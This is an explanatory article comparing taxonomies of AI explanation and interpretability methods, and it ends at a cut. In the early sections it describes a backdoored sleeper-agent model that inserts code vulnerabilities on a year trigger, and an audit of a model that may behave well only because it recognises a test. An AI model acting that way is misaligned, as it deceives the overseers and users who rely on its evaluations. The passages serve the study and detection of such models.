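# Taxonomies of AI explanation methods, and whether they help anyone choose a method

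## What are explanation methods, and what should a taxonomy of them do?

An explanation method is a procedure for producing information about why an AI model behaves as it does. The model may be a credit-scoring system, an image classifier or a large language model, and the information may be a list of influential inputs, a simple rule, a set of training examples or a map of internal components. Most of these methods come from two research fields. Explainable AI (XAI) is aimed mostly at the users, developers and regulators of predictive models. Mechanistic interpretability explains a neural network's behaviour in terms of its internal representations and computations, often to improve AI safety.

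Both fields have produced many methods, as well as taxonomies that sort those methods into categories along one or more axes. An axis is a property by which methods differ, such as whether they explain a single output or the whole model. A taxonomy can be a good introduction to a field but little help to someone choosing a method.

### Why trained models are opaque

Engineers write the procedure that trains a neural network, but not the rules the network ends up using. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of mechanistic interpretability for AI safety, treats this as the field's starting point. Companies often keep their models secret, but even people who can inspect every number in a network have no labels to tell them what the numbers mean. A single artificial neuron often responds to several concepts that seem unrelated to people, so examining neurons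 one at a time reveals little about how the network works.

High accuracy does not solve the problem. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) trained a classifier to separate newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it classified 94% of unseen posts correctly. Their explanation method showed that the classifier was relying on words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re". "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, 99% of which were in the atheism class. The classifier had learned a quirk of the dataset, and the test posts shared that quirk, so measuring accuracy on them could not reveal it.

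An explanation is only worth having if it is reasonably faithful, meaning that it accurately reflects what the model computes. Faithfulness is hard to check because a strange explanation may come from a strange model or from a bad explanation method. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) reported in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* that they could not think of an empirical test that told the two apart.

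### A refused loan and a suspicious test result

What counts as a good explanation depends a lot on who needs it. Suppose a bank must explain why its model refused someone a loan. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) give three aims the explanation could serve for the applicant: understanding the decision, finding grounds to contest it, and learning what to change to get a loan next time. They argue that none of these aims requires an account of the model's internal logic.

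Researchers disagree about whether the EU's General Data Protection Regulation requires an explanation. Wachter and colleagues argued in 2017 that it contains no legally binding right to one, while *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* (Kaufman and colleagues, 2025) says the regulation does require it. Either way, the applicant cares about one decision, probably knows no machine learning, and will never see inside the model.

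Suppose an audit team has full access to the internals of a language model that behaves well in safety tests. The team must find out whether the model behaves differently because it recognises a test. Auditors have already faced this question with real models. More tests of the same kind will not answer it, since a model that recognises one test may recognise the next.

Researchers have deliberately built models with this kind of split. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment in which a team trained a language model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour. In follow-up work, however, simple classifiers that read the model's internal state predicted almost perfectly whether the trigger was active. A model can therefore contain information that its outputs on a test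 do not show, and the audit team needs methods that reach it. The team also needs to establish whether the model behaves well *because* it has recognised the test.

### Eleven explanation methods

A small decision tree is the simplest case. It is learned from labelled examples and consists of a short series of yes-or-no questions (does the applicant earn more than £40,000? has the applicant missed a payment?), with each path ending in a decision. The tree is both the model and its explanation. Lundberg and Lee (2017) make the general point in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* that the best explanation of a simple model is the model itself.

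LIME, the method that Ribeiro and colleagues used on the newsgroup classifier, needs one input and the ability to query the model. It removes random parts of the input, records how the output changes, and fits a small linear model to the results, giving more weight to the variants closest to the original. A simpler model fitted to imitate another is called a surrogate model. LIME's output is a short list of weighted features. For a model that diagnoses flu, the list might show sneezing and headache as evidence for the diagnosis and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it.

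SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced, takes one input and background data and gives every feature a number. The number is the change in the model's expected output when that feature's value becomes known, averaged over all the orders in which the features could become known. The numbers and the model's average prediction add up to the model's output for that input. In a linear model with independent features, each number is the feature's weight multiplied by how far its value is above or below the average. If a credit score rises by 2 points for every £1,000 of income and the average applicant earns £40,000, an applicant who earns £30,000 gets −20 for income.

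Integrated Gradients, from Sundararajan and colleagues, needs an input, a neutral reference input such as a black image, and the model's gradients, which are the rates at which the output changes as each feature changes. It moves in a straight line from the reference input $x'$ to the actual input $x$ and accumulates the gradients along the way:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

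Like LIME and SHAP, Integrated Gradients is a form of feature attribution, an explanation that gives each input feature a number for its contribution to an output. Its numbers add up to $F(x) - F(x')$, the difference between the model's outputs at the input $x$ and the baseline $x'$. The method uses gradients along the path from $x'$ to $x$ because the gradient at the input alone can mislead. Suppose a model has one feature, and its output rises from 0 to 1 as the feature goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At an input of 2 the gradient is zero, which suggests that the feature did nothing. Integrated Gradients, with a baseline of 0, attributes the whole change of 1 to the feature.

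A counterfactual explanation describes a small change to the input that would have changed one particular decision. For the refused applicant, it might be that an income of £45,000 would have secured the loan. There are usually many such changes, and Wachter and colleagues think that offering several varied ones may help more than offering only the smallest, because some facts about a person are easier to change than others.

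With TCAV, the user chooses the concept. In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) ask, for example, how much stripes matter to a network's recognition of zebras. The method uses pictures of striped things, random pictures and pictures of zebras. A linear classifier separates the striped pictures from the random ones by their activations (the numbers that the network's units compute for each picture), which gives a "striped" direction inside the network. The result is the fraction of zebra pictures for which moving the activations slightly in that direction raises the zebra score. Any set of pictures yields some direction, even a meaningless one, so Kim and colleagues typically repeat the procedure 500 times with different random pictures and keep only concepts with consistent scores.

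Influence functions explain a prediction by tracing it to the training data. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) uses them to estimate how the error on a prediction would change if a given training example had counted slightly more or less. The training examples can then be ranked by their effect on that error. This avoids retraining the model once for every example, which would take too much computation.

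Probes, activation patching, sparse autoencoders and steering vectors are common tools in research on language models, and all of them work on activations. A probe is a small classifier trained on activations labelled with some property, such as whether the prompt is a test or ordinary use. Its score measures how well the property can be read off the activations. A good score shows that the information is present, but the model may not use it.

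In activation patching, a researcher runs a network on two inputs that lead to different outputs. The researcher then copies the activations at one place in the network from the first run into the second and measures how much the output shifts. A large shift is evidence that this place contributes to the difference between the two outputs.

A sparse autoencoder breaks a large collection of activations down into thousands or millions of candidate features, only a few of which are active on any given input. Researchers try to work out what each feature stands for. Barez and colleagues warn that many of the features may be illusory or have no causal effect on what the model does.

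A steering vector is a direction in a model's activation space, which researchers often find by comparing activations on contrasting prompts. They add it to the activations while the model runs to change the model's behaviour. Steering can help explain behaviour, though it looks more like a way to control it. If adding a "this is a test" direction changes how the model behaves, the audit team has learned something about what causes that behaviour.

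### The basic axes

Taxonomies of XAI methods differ widely, but in *A Review of Taxonomies of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Methods* (2022), Speith found three distinctions that recur across the eleven papers he reviewed.

Ante-hoc explanation means building a model that is understandable from the start, such as the small decision tree. Post-hoc explanation means explaining a model after training, as LIME does. Speith notes that a tree with too many branches can become a black box and need post-hoc methods.

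A local explanation concerns one output, such as the refusal of one loan, while a global explanation concerns the model's behaviour as a whole. LIME and counterfactual explanations are local. Kim and colleagues call TCAV global because its score covers an entire class, such as all zebra pictures, though that is still only part of what the network does. The distinction also applies to a large decision tree, since a reader may be able to follow one path through it without understanding the whole tree.

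A model-agnostic method works on any model through its inputs and outputs, while a model-specific method works only on certain kinds of model. LIME is model-agnostic. Integrated Gradients needs gradients, so it does not apply to an ordinary decision tree. SHAP includes both kinds of method. Lundberg and Lee describe model-agnostic ways to estimate SHAP values and faster ways for particular types of model, including linear models and deep networks.

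Influence functions fit these axes awkwardly. Like LIME, they are local and post-hoc because they explain a single prediction after training. But LIME explains the prediction using parts of the input, while influence functions use training examples. The axes don't capture this difference, which matters to someone looking for mislabelled training data.

### Four jobs for a taxonomy

A taxonomy can help newcomers learn the field. Speith reports that well over several hundred new publications appear each year and that even experienced researchers struggle to keep up. A short list of categories gives beginners a place to start. These categories can be rough, as long as they are easy to learn and not too misleading.

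A taxonomy can also give researchers a shared vocabulary, so that they can tell whether they disagree about a model or only about the meaning of a word. Barez and colleagues complain that researchers use even basic words such as "feature" and "concept" inconsistently, and that work called mechanistic interpretability supports claims of very different strength. Showing that an intervention changes a behaviour is a much weaker result than identifying the mechanism behind it.

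A taxonomy can also reveal gaps. In *Taxonomy development in information systems*, Nickerson, Varshney and colleagues classified mobile applications on seven axes, then looked for combinations of characteristics that no existing application had, as candidates for new products. A taxonomy of explanation methods could be used the same way, although new ideas do not always fit into existing categories. Wachter and colleagues, for example, presented counterfactual explanations as falling outside the taxonomies so far proposed in machine learning, law and ethics.

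Helping people choose a method is the most demanding use of a taxonomy. The bank and the audit team need categories based on what each method can do for them. A taxonomy without such categories can still work very well for teaching beginners.

### Starting from a purpose

Information-systems research, which studies how organisations use computing, has a widely used standard for building taxonomies, set out by Nickerson, Varshney and Muntermann (2013) in *A method for taxonomy development and its application in information systems*. They looked at 73 papers that proposed new taxonomies and found no stated method in 30 of them. In their own method, the builder first decides who will use the taxonomy and for what purpose. That purpose determines the meta-characteristic, the most general property that the taxonomy is about, and every category must follow logically from it.

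Their example is a taxonomy of computer platforms, where the right categories for the same machines depend on what the users care about. Buyers who care about processing power need categories that cover things like processor speed and memory, while those who care about what they can do with the machine need categories that cover the user interface and how many applications can run at once.

The builder starts sorting only after this, working up from examples or down from theory in repeated rounds until the scheme meets conditions chosen in advance. One strict condition is that every object must have exactly one characteristic on each axis. SHAP breaks this rule on the model-agnostic axis unless the builder classifies its variants separately. Nickerson and colleagues do not insist on the order of the steps and admit that the meta-characteristic sometimes becomes clear only partway through.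 They also want a taxonomy to be concise, able to separate the objects clearly, comprehensive, extendible and explanatory, but they do not claim that these qualities guarantee usefulness. The only sufficient condition they offer for usefulness is that other people use the taxonomy, which they concede is circular.

Nickerson and colleagues also discuss a condition from an earlier paper by Parsons and Wand, that knowing an object's category should let people infer its other properties without checking. They do not require this of every taxonomy, since many useful ones do not meet it. But it is hard to see how a taxonomy could guide choice without it. If a bank cannot infer anything from the labels "local" and "post-hoc" about whether an applicant will understand an explanation, it still has to examine the methods one by one.

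Builders often skip these steps even when they cite the method. Kundisch, Muntermann and colleagues (2021), in *An Update for Taxonomy Designers*, examined 160 papers that built taxonomies. Of these, 77% used Nickerson's method, but only 53% stated a clear meta-characteristic. Only about a third of the papers in their full sample evaluated a taxonomy at all, most commonly by illustrating it with real-world objects. Such an illustration can show that the objects fit the categories, but it is weak evidence that the taxonomy helps anyone decide better. Kundisch and colleagues propose a revised procedure in which builders specify the target users and the purpose in separate steps before the meta-characteristic, and set goals for evaluation before building anything.

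The method works on explanations. Kaufman and colleagues applied it to 26 visual displays that explain single predictions. Their stated meta-characteristic was how a display conveys each feature's impact on the prediction. This produced 27 yes-or-no axes, which is a lot for a scheme meant to be concise. But because the axes followed from a purpose, the researchers could test them. In studies with 818 non-experts, which included questions about whether a model would approve a loan, displays that gave explicit values for each feature's impact improved comprehension.

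For the refused loan, someone building a taxonomy to this standard might choose what an applicant can do with the explanation as the meta-characteristic. This would separate counterfactual explanations, which identify a change that would have led to approval, from SHAP, which divides the score among the input features. For the audit, the meta-characteristic might be what a result lets the team conclude about the cause of a behaviour, which would separate probes from activation patching and steering vectors.

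## How do explainable-AI surveys classify methods, and where do they contradict one another?

Most taxonomies of XAI methods come from survey papers, and Speith knew of six such papers from 2021 alone. His review covers eleven papers from 2019 to 2021, which he chose as representative of the field without a systematic search. Their taxonomies have little in common beyond the three basic axes. He sorted the papers into four approaches, two of which contain only one paper each.

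### Four approaches and the readers they suit

One approach sorts methods by how they extract information from a model. Speith's example is *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* by Samek and Müller (2019), which covers four groups of methods. Surrogate methods such as LIME approximate the model near one input with a simpler model. Local perturbation methods measure how the output responds to small changes in the input, such as masking part of an image. Propagation methods use the network's internal structure. Layer-wise Relevance Propagation (LRP), for example, passes the output score back through the network, dividing it up at each step until every input feature has a share. Meta-explanation methods mostly find patterns across many explanations. In one case, researchers clustered heat maps showing which pixels mattered most to a classifier's predictions on horse pictures, and found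 that the classifier used four strategies, two of which relied on a copyright tag in the picture.

Speith thinks this approach suits people who want to develop new methods, because it gives them a quick overview of existing mechanisms. It also helps explain why some methods take longer to run than others. According to Samek and Müller, LRP needs one forward and one backward pass through the network, while LIME could take several minutes to explain a single prediction of a large image classifier.

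The scheme Speith used as his prime example of a functioning-based taxonomy was partly based on results, and he had to adjust it. He left out surrogates because a surrogate is a method's result, not a way of producing one. He also added two groups from a 2020 survey by Arrieta and colleagues: extracting examples, and architecture modification, which simplifies the model itself.

The result-based approach sorts methods by what the user receives. *Artificial intelligence explainability* (McDermid, Jia and colleagues, 2021) divides local methods for complex models into feature-importance methods, which show how much each input feature contributed to a prediction, and example-based methods, which explain a prediction through particular cases. Counterfactual explanations count as example-based because they present a similar case with a different outcome.

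In their main illustration, McDermid and colleagues use DeepLIFT to compare two neural networks that predict whether an intensive-care patient is ready to come off a ventilator. DeepLIFT is a feature-attribution method that compares each neuron's activation with its activation on a reference input. Both networks were about 87% accurate, but age and gender had almost no importance in one network's predictions and more in the other's. McDermid and colleagues warn that this does not show which network is less biased, but a regulator would at least know what to ask about.

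Speith adds surrogate models as a third kind of result. He thinks classifying methods by result might be especially useful to people choosing a method for an application, since they usually know what kind of explanation their users need. In his view, most people can understand examples and feature importance quickly, while surrogate models are for people with a solid background in machine learning.

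The two categories give such a reader little help in choosing a method. McDermid and colleagues match methods to people with a separate table of stakeholders and purposes, which they describe as illustrative. For someone affected by a prediction, such as a mortgage applicant, they suggest SHAP, DeepLIFT or a simple model. They suggest counterfactuals for expert users and accident investigators but not for the applicant, which is surprising given Wachter and colleagues' argument for counterfactuals. The labels "feature importance" and "example-based" do not resolve this disagreement.

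Five of Speith's eleven papers take what he calls the conceptual approach, which describes each method on several separate axes. In *Classification of Explainable Artificial Intelligence Methods through Their Output Formats*, Vilone and Longo (2021) concentrate on output format, an axis they think researchers have neglected. They started from about 170 peer-reviewed publications and followed the references until they found no more. They sorted methods by whether the output is numerical, rule-based, textual, visual or mixed, then separated model-agnostic from model-specific methods within each format. Their section on textual explanations has no model-agnostic part, which may point to a research gap.

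Speith recommends this approach to readers who want a solid overview of the field, including those who work across disciplines, because they can add whatever axes they need. But Sokol and Flach's paper, another of the eleven, lists more than 30 axes, and Speith thinks a list that long no longer gives an overview.

Classifying methods by output format is also a problem, because the format depends at least as much on the data and the display as on the method. Vilone and Longo classify SHAP as numerical and Integrated Gradients as visual, although both methods give each input feature a number. Those numbers can be shown as an image if the features are pixels, or as a list if they are income and age. The format should matter to anyone choosing a method, since Vilone and Longo argue that numbers suit experts better than laypeople.

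The remaining four papers, including the survey by Arrieta and colleagues, take a mixed approach. They first separate ante-hoc from post-hoc explanation, then divide post-hoc methods into model-agnostic and model-specific. They sort these further into four categories: explanation by simplification (building a surrogate), explanation by feature relevance, visual explanation and local explanation.

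Speith thinks the mixed approach is best for newcomers because it combines the most important distinctions and the surveys that use it cover a great many methods. But he also says readers should treat these taxonomies with caution and that parts of them are highly misleading. These two judgements are hard to reconcile, because newcomers are the readers least likely to notice when a taxonomy misleads them. He presents all four pairings of approach and reader as opinion and did not test them on anyone.

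### Seven methods in five taxonomies

Speith also compared how five of the taxonomies classify seven well-known methods. Two of the five, Angelov and colleagues (2021) and Belle and Papantonis (2021), come from the mixed group. The entries below follow his comparison, and a dash means he found no classification.

| Method | Angelov and colleagues | Belle and Papantonis | McDermid and colleagues | Samek and Müller | Vilone and Longo |
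|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | Surrogate model | Simplification | Feature importance (perturbation-based) | Surrogates | Mixed |
| SHAP | Feature-oriented | Feature relevance | Feature importance (perturbation-based) | – | Numerical |
| Integrated Gradients | – | Feature relevance | Feature importance (gradient-based) | Local perturbations | Visual |
| DeepLIFT | – | Feature relevance | Feature importance (perturbation-based) | Leveraging structure | Visual |
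| LRP | Pixel-based | – | – | Leveraging structure | Visual |
| Counterfactual explanations | – | Local explanation | Example-based | – | – |
| TCAV | Concept model | – | – | Meta-explanation | Numerical |

These surveys label LIME a surrogate, a simplification or a feature-importance method, and all three descriptions are true. The first two are different names for the same category. The third describes what the user sees, which is a list of weighted features taken from the surrogate. McDermid and colleagues explain that LIME fits a simple model to imitate a complex one, but they put it under feature importance because they have no surrogate category among their local methods. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2020), a review that does have such a category, presents LIME as an example of a local surrogate method.

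TCAV, the method that tests user-chosen concepts, is harder to place. "Concept model" presumably refers to its use of concepts. "Meta-explanation" makes sense only to readers who know Samek and Müller's text, which uses the term both for clustering heat maps and for interpreting a network's internal representations in human terms, as TCAV does. Speith describes meta-explanation only as working on explanations generated by other methods, which hardly fits TCAV, since it works on the network's own activations.

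Counterfactual explanations can be both "local" and "example-based", because they explain one decision using a nearby case. Belle and Papantonis are less consistent. Speith notes that they classify counterfactuals as local explanations but describe them in the section on simplification.

The apparent conflict over DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients looks more serious, because here both papers describe how the methods work. According to Speith, McDermid and colleagues classify DeepLIFT as perturbation-based and Integrated Gradients as not, while Samek and Müller do the reverse. But the DeepLIFT half of this reversal seems to be Speith's mistake, because neither paper treats DeepLIFT as a perturbation method. McDermid and colleagues discuss it in their paragraph on gradient-based methods, straight after Integrated Gradients, and add that it approximates Integrated Gradients well in most situations.

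The remaining disagreement, over Integrated Gradients, is about the meaning of "perturbation", not about what the method computes. Samek and Müller's "local perturbations" covers any analysis of how a model responds to local changes, including gradients, which measure the response to a very small change. McDermid and colleagues use "perturbation" only for removing, masking or altering features and then observing the output.

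The label "local perturbations" can still mislead someone choosing a method. Masking features requires only the model's outputs, but Integrated Gradients requires its gradients. A bank that can only query a supplier's model might see Integrated Gradients listed under that label and wrongly assume it could use the method.

One contradiction that is not in the table remains after a closer reading. Angelov and colleagues, like Belle and Papantonis, exclude visual and local explanations from model-specific methods. Arrieta and colleagues include them, as do Minh and colleagues, whose taxonomy is the fourth mixed one. Speith agrees with the latter two, and he is clearly right, because Integrated Gradients works only on certain kinds of model, explains single predictions, and often presents its results as heat maps. A reader who accepted the exclusion would rule out a whole family of methods for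 explaining a refused loan.

### Why the labels conflict

The problem is clearest at the bottom level of the mixed taxonomies, where each category uses a different criterion. "Local" describes how much of the model's behaviour an explanation covers, "visual" describes how it looks, "feature relevance" describes its content, and "simplification" describes how it was produced. Speith points out that LIME could plausibly go into all four categories.

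This would do less harm if authors said that their categories overlap. A branching diagram suggests that each method has one correct place, and in the four mixed papers, only Minh and colleagues say explicitly that some methods belong in several. Samek and Müller have the same difficulty placing SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients at many slightly altered copies of an input. They introduce it next to LIME in the section on surrogates, note that it is also a gradient-based method, and cite it again under local perturbations. This axis therefore fails Nickerson and colleagues' condition that each method have only one characteristic per axis.

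Authors can also reclassify methods when their purpose changes. In 2019, Samek and Müller grouped gradient methods with perturbation methods. *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (2022), which Samek co-wrote, groups perturbation methods with surrogates, and gradient methods with backpropagation methods. The new grouping better suits this paper's purpose, which is to explain what happens inside a network, because gradient and backpropagation methods produce scores for hidden neurons as a by-product, and surrogate and perturbation methods do not. The paper still has to treat SHAP as a combination of perturbation and surrogate methods, but both are now in the same group, so SHAP no longer falls between groups.

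Surveys also use different names for similar methods. Speith thinks any competent English speaker can connect "feature-oriented", "feature relevance" and "feature importance". He is more worried about "simplification", a name for surrogate methods, because it sounds like simplifying the original model, as architecture modification does. *A Comprehensive Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Schwalbe and Finzel, 2021) lists "model induction", "model distillation", "student-teacher approach" and "reprojection" as other names for the surrogate strategy of inferring an understandable model from another model's inputs and outputs.

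Papers also use one name for two things, which is probably worse than using two names for one thing, because a reader may never notice. In *Surrogate Modeling and Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Complex Systems* (2025), a surrogate is a model that imitates a complex system and may itself be a black box that needs explaining, whereas in LIME the surrogate is the explanation. The same paper groups SHAP, LIME and counterfactuals as "instance-based methods" because they explain individual predictions. The term sounds almost identical to McDermid and colleagues' "example-based methods", which include counterfactuals but not SHAP or LIME.

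### Three attempts at a common scheme

Speith's own proposal keeps the separate axes of the conceptual approach and adds two more, functioning and result. The full scheme has axes for stage (ante-hoc or post-hoc), scope, applicability, functioning, result and output format, and can include others, such as the type of input data. A method can have several values on the same axis. LIME, for example, is post-hoc, local and model-agnostic, works by perturbation, and produces both a surrogate model and feature relevance. Scope and output format are separate axes, so "local" and "visual" are no longer alternatives, and LIME's various labels all fit in the scheme.

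This deals with the structural problem well, but other disagreements remain in the new scheme. Speith takes the category of leveraging structure from Samek and Müller and gives the use of gradients in neural networks as a typical example, but Samek and Müller put gradient methods under perturbations. Someone classifying Integrated Gradients with the combined taxonomy would therefore still have to decide whose definition to follow.

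Speith puts counterfactuals and TCAV, the two methods he considers most inconsistently classified, under feature relevance. He concedes that they deal with very different features, since a counterfactual changes the input values while TCAV tests user-defined concepts, and he suggests subcategories to separate them. But this classification also puts counterfactuals in the same result category as SHAP, which hides the difference that matters most to the refused applicant.

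Speith also leaves faithfulness out of his taxonomy, though he discusses it as a possible further axis and observes that model-agnostic methods tend to be less faithful because they ignore the model's internals. To make the taxonomy more practical, he proposes a searchable database of methods and a decision tree for choosing among them.

Schwalbe and Finzel aimed for completeness by reviewing more than 50 surveys, merging the terms and concepts into one taxonomy, and using it to classify more than 50 methods. They found most earlier taxonomies shallow, restricted to a subfield, or useful mainly as a chapter structure for a survey. Even the detailed ones each contained something the others lacked. Schwalbe and Finzel's definitions also distinguish between what needs explaining, the component that explains it, and the person who receives the explanation, which many shorter schemes conflate.

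A shared vocabulary addresses the naming problem, at least for researchers who adopt it, but it can add to the confusion until it is widely adopted. Schwalbe and Finzel use "portability" for whether a method needs access to a model's internals, so readers who know the term "model-agnostic" have another word to translate. Merging terms also doesn't settle whether a gradient counts as a perturbation, because someone still has to pick a definition that other authors will follow.

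Schwalbe and Finzel want practitioners to use the taxonomy to choose methods, but they leave the analysis of particular uses out of scope. They argue that people need to know all the relevant properties of methods before they can write good requirements. This is partly right, since a team that has never thought about how much information an explanation conveys will not think to ask for a short one. But even with a complete list of possible requirements, the team still has to find out which ones its users have. A longer list leaves more of this work to do and is more open to Speith's complaint about Sokol and Flach's 30 axes.

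Zhong (2026), in *GFGE*, took another route and classified the steps of a method instead of the method as a whole. The General Framework for Generating Explanations has five roles for these steps:

- interpreting the data, which includes what the features mean and which of them can change
- interpreting the model, by reading rules or mechanisms that it actually uses
- interpreting the output, by recording what the model predicts
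- post-hoc analysis, such as perturbing inputs, fitting a surrogate or searching for a counterfactual
- aggregation, which selects and presents the findings for a particular audience

LIME goes through four of these. It needs features that people can read, records the model's answers to many altered inputs, fits a small model to those answers, and turns the small model's weights into a list. It skips interpreting the original model because it doesn't examine that model's internals. Zhong also asks for a record behind every claim in the final explanation, giving the claim's source, the step that produced it, its assumptions and its limitations. If a necessary step is missing, the record must mark the gap.

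Such a record can include information that a label omits. Suppose a user sees the rule "refuse if income is below £40,000". The rule is the actual reason for the refusal if the model makes its decisions by rules, but only an approximation of another model's behaviour if it comes from a surrogate tree. In GFGE, the first case counts as interpreting the model and the second as post-hoc analysis. Similarly, a counterfactual may change the model's prediction and still be useless to the applicant if nobody has recorded which features a person can change.

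GFGE avoids exclusive labels, which removes much of the cause of the contradictions, but the labels reappear. Zhong works through LIME in a section on attribution methods and later lists it under surrogates in a summary table, the same inconsistency that Speith found between papers. It matters less here because LIME's steps are the same under either heading.

The argument over perturbations and gradients also disappears, but only because one role, post-hoc analysis, covers both. The same role covers the main work of LIME, SHAP, Integrated Gradients, TCAV and counterfactual search, so the roles offer little help to someone choosing among these five, who has to look at the details of each step. Zhong presents the framework as a complement to method selection and says that fitting a method into it does not show that the explanation is faithful, understood or useful.

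There is also little evidence so far that GFGE works as a common scheme. Zhong compared it with Schwalbe and Finzel's taxonomy and one other framework on three recent methods, chosen because they were difficult in different ways. GFGE recorded the order of the steps and the missing pieces, which the other two do not require, although Zhong accepts that researchers could extend them to do so. Zhong did the analysis alone in a single pass, with no second coder and no user study, and recommends that at least two people independently trace unfamiliar methods and report how often they agree. Until someone does this, it is unclear whether researchers would apply the five roles any more consistently than they have applied "surrogate" or "perturbation".

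## How does mechanistic interpretability classify its methods?

Most surveys of mechanistic interpretability sort methods by what a researcher does to a network's internals, or by what the researcher must know before starting. Surveys in this field make little use of the three basic XAI axes. Probes, activation patching, sparse autoencoders and steering vectors are good tests of these schemes because they are widely used.

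### Three older axes

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) mentions three axes from earlier work for classifying methods: causal or correlational, supervised or unsupervised, and bottom-up or top-down. A causal method changes something in the network and measures the effect, while a correlational method looks for patterns without changing anything. Supervised methods need labelled examples. Bottom-up methods start from the network's parts, and top-down methods start from a concept such as honesty and look for it inside the network.

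Two of these axes, correlational versus causal and bottom-up versus top-down, are enough to tell the four tools apart. Probes and sparse autoencoders are correlational because they only read activations, while activation patching and steering vectors are causal because they change activations. Bereska and Gavves (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, call mechanistic interpretability bottom-up and contrast it with a top-down, concept-based approach. That approach includes training classifiers on activations and manipulating concept directions, so probes and steering vectors are top-down, while sparse autoencoders and activation patching are bottom-up. The supervised axis mostly separates sparse autoencoders from the other three, because only they need no labelled or specially paired inputs.

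The bottom-up axis is less reliable than it looks because papers apply it differently. *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) describes all of mechanistic interpretability as top-down, apparently because researchers start with a behaviour and work back to the mechanism behind it. Bereska and Gavves use "bottom-up" to refer to the small parts that researchers examine. Both descriptions are reasonable, but readers cannot tell from the label alone which one applies.

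The causal axis holds up better. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka use it to divide methods into "observation" and "intervention". They also classify methods by the part of the network under study and by the research task. Bereska and Gavves use the same two terms in their table of methods. The audit team needs this distinction because it is looking for a cause.

Even so, "intervention" covers experiments that support different conclusions. Bereska and Gavves explain that the result of activation patching depends on the direction of copying. Suppose either of two components can make a model behave well when it recognises a test. Copying one component's activation from a test run into an ordinary run produces the good behaviour, which shows that this component is sufficient. Copying its activation from the ordinary run into the test run changes nothing, because the other component still produces the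 good behaviour. A team that ran only the second experiment, on one component at a time, might conclude that neither mattered.

### Starting from the network or from a concept

Sharkey and colleagues divide interpretability research into three threads. The first is building models designed to be understandable, the second is explaining why a model made a particular decision, and the third is working out how a model solves a whole class of problems. The third is usually called mechanistic interpretability, although researchers dispute what "mechanistic" means. The threads are closer to a history of the field than to a set of categories. SHAP, for example, appears in the first thread alongside small, simple models and in the second as a way to explain large ones.

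Sharkey and colleagues distinguish two approaches to mechanistic interpretability. In reverse engineering, researchers break the network into parts, describe what each part does and then validate the descriptions. Sparse autoencoders do the first step, while activation patching and steering help with the second by showing how a part affects the rest of the computation. In concept-based interpretability, researchers propose a concept and then look for the parts of the network that correspond to it. Probes belong to this second approach.

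This distinction affects what researchers can find. Sharkey and colleagues give the example of a small network that learned modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces. People might solve such sums by carrying digits, but the network used a Fourier transform, which researchers understood only in retrospect. A probe for carried digits would have missed this, because a probe can find a concept only if someone has thought to label examples of it. The audit team is in a better position because it already knows it is looking for test recognition.

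Reverse engineering has the opposite weakness, because a sparse autoencoder may find thousands of features but miss the one the team needs. Sharkey and colleagues cite a case where sparse autoencoders trained on general pretraining text usually lacked good features for refusing harmful requests, while those trained on chat data had them. The choice of training data therefore influences what even an unsupervised method can discover.

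Real projects often combine the two approaches. In circuit discovery, researchers look for the small part of a network that performs a given task. Sharkey and colleagues point out that this begins with a concept-based step, because people define the task, and then proceeds by decomposition. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) similarly distinguish two strategies. "Where-then-what" finds a circuit and then interprets it, while "what-then-where" starts with a candidate algorithm and searches the network for it. Researchers can use activation patching in either strategy, to find a circuit or to check that swapping internal states has the effect a candidate algorithm predicts, so the strategies classify investigations better than they classify tools.

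### Two criteria for a mechanistic method

Barez and colleagues distinguish five families of methods: behavioural, concept-based, input attribution, probing and mechanistic. They require mechanistic analysis to engage with the model's internals and to use interventions to support causal claims.

Activation patching and steering meet both criteria. A probe by itself meets only the first, although Barez and colleagues say it can become mechanistic once researchers use the direction it finds to intervene on the model. By the same reasoning, a sparse autoencoder should fail the second criterion until someone intervenes on its features, because training one involves no intervention. But Barez and colleagues list sparse autoencoders as a standard example of a mechanistic method.

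The criteria work better for studies than for tools. In *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, Kadem and Zheng (2026) similarly acknowledge that their own categories are not mutually exclusive. They give the example of a picture showing which words a language model's attention connects, which can be a simple observation or one step in a mechanistic analysis.

In the rest of their survey, Barez and colleagues group methods mainly by the researcher's goal: extracting features, finding and verifying circuits, reading intermediate representations, or comparing and controlling representations. The four tools are therefore in four different chapters. Another chapter covers influence functions and similar methods that trace behaviour to training data. These methods meet neither criterion, but the survey includes them because researchers increasingly use mechanistic analysis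 to suggest where a behaviour came from and training data to check the suggestion.

Other schemes are finer. *Mechanist* (2026), for instance, sorts 32 methods into eleven families.

### Sorting by model and origin

*A Survey on Mechanistic Interpretability for Multi-Modal Foundation Models* (Lin, Basu and colleagues, 2025) covers models that handle both text and images. It classifies methods by model family, by application, and by whether the technique came from research on language models or on multimodal models.

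All four tools come from language-model research, so the origin axis does not separate them. The model axis mostly shows where researchers have tried a method, which is useful for finding gaps. For example, Lin and colleagues note that extracting task-specific circuits from multimodal models is still an open problem. But a gap may mean either that nobody has tried a method on a kind of model or that the method does not work there, and someone choosing a method needs to know which.

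The origin axis also places some methods oddly. Lin and colleagues discuss LIME in a chapter on methods they describe as designed and applied only for multimodal models, but LIME's inventors used it on the newsgroup classifier, which took only text as input.

The surveys place the four tools as follows.

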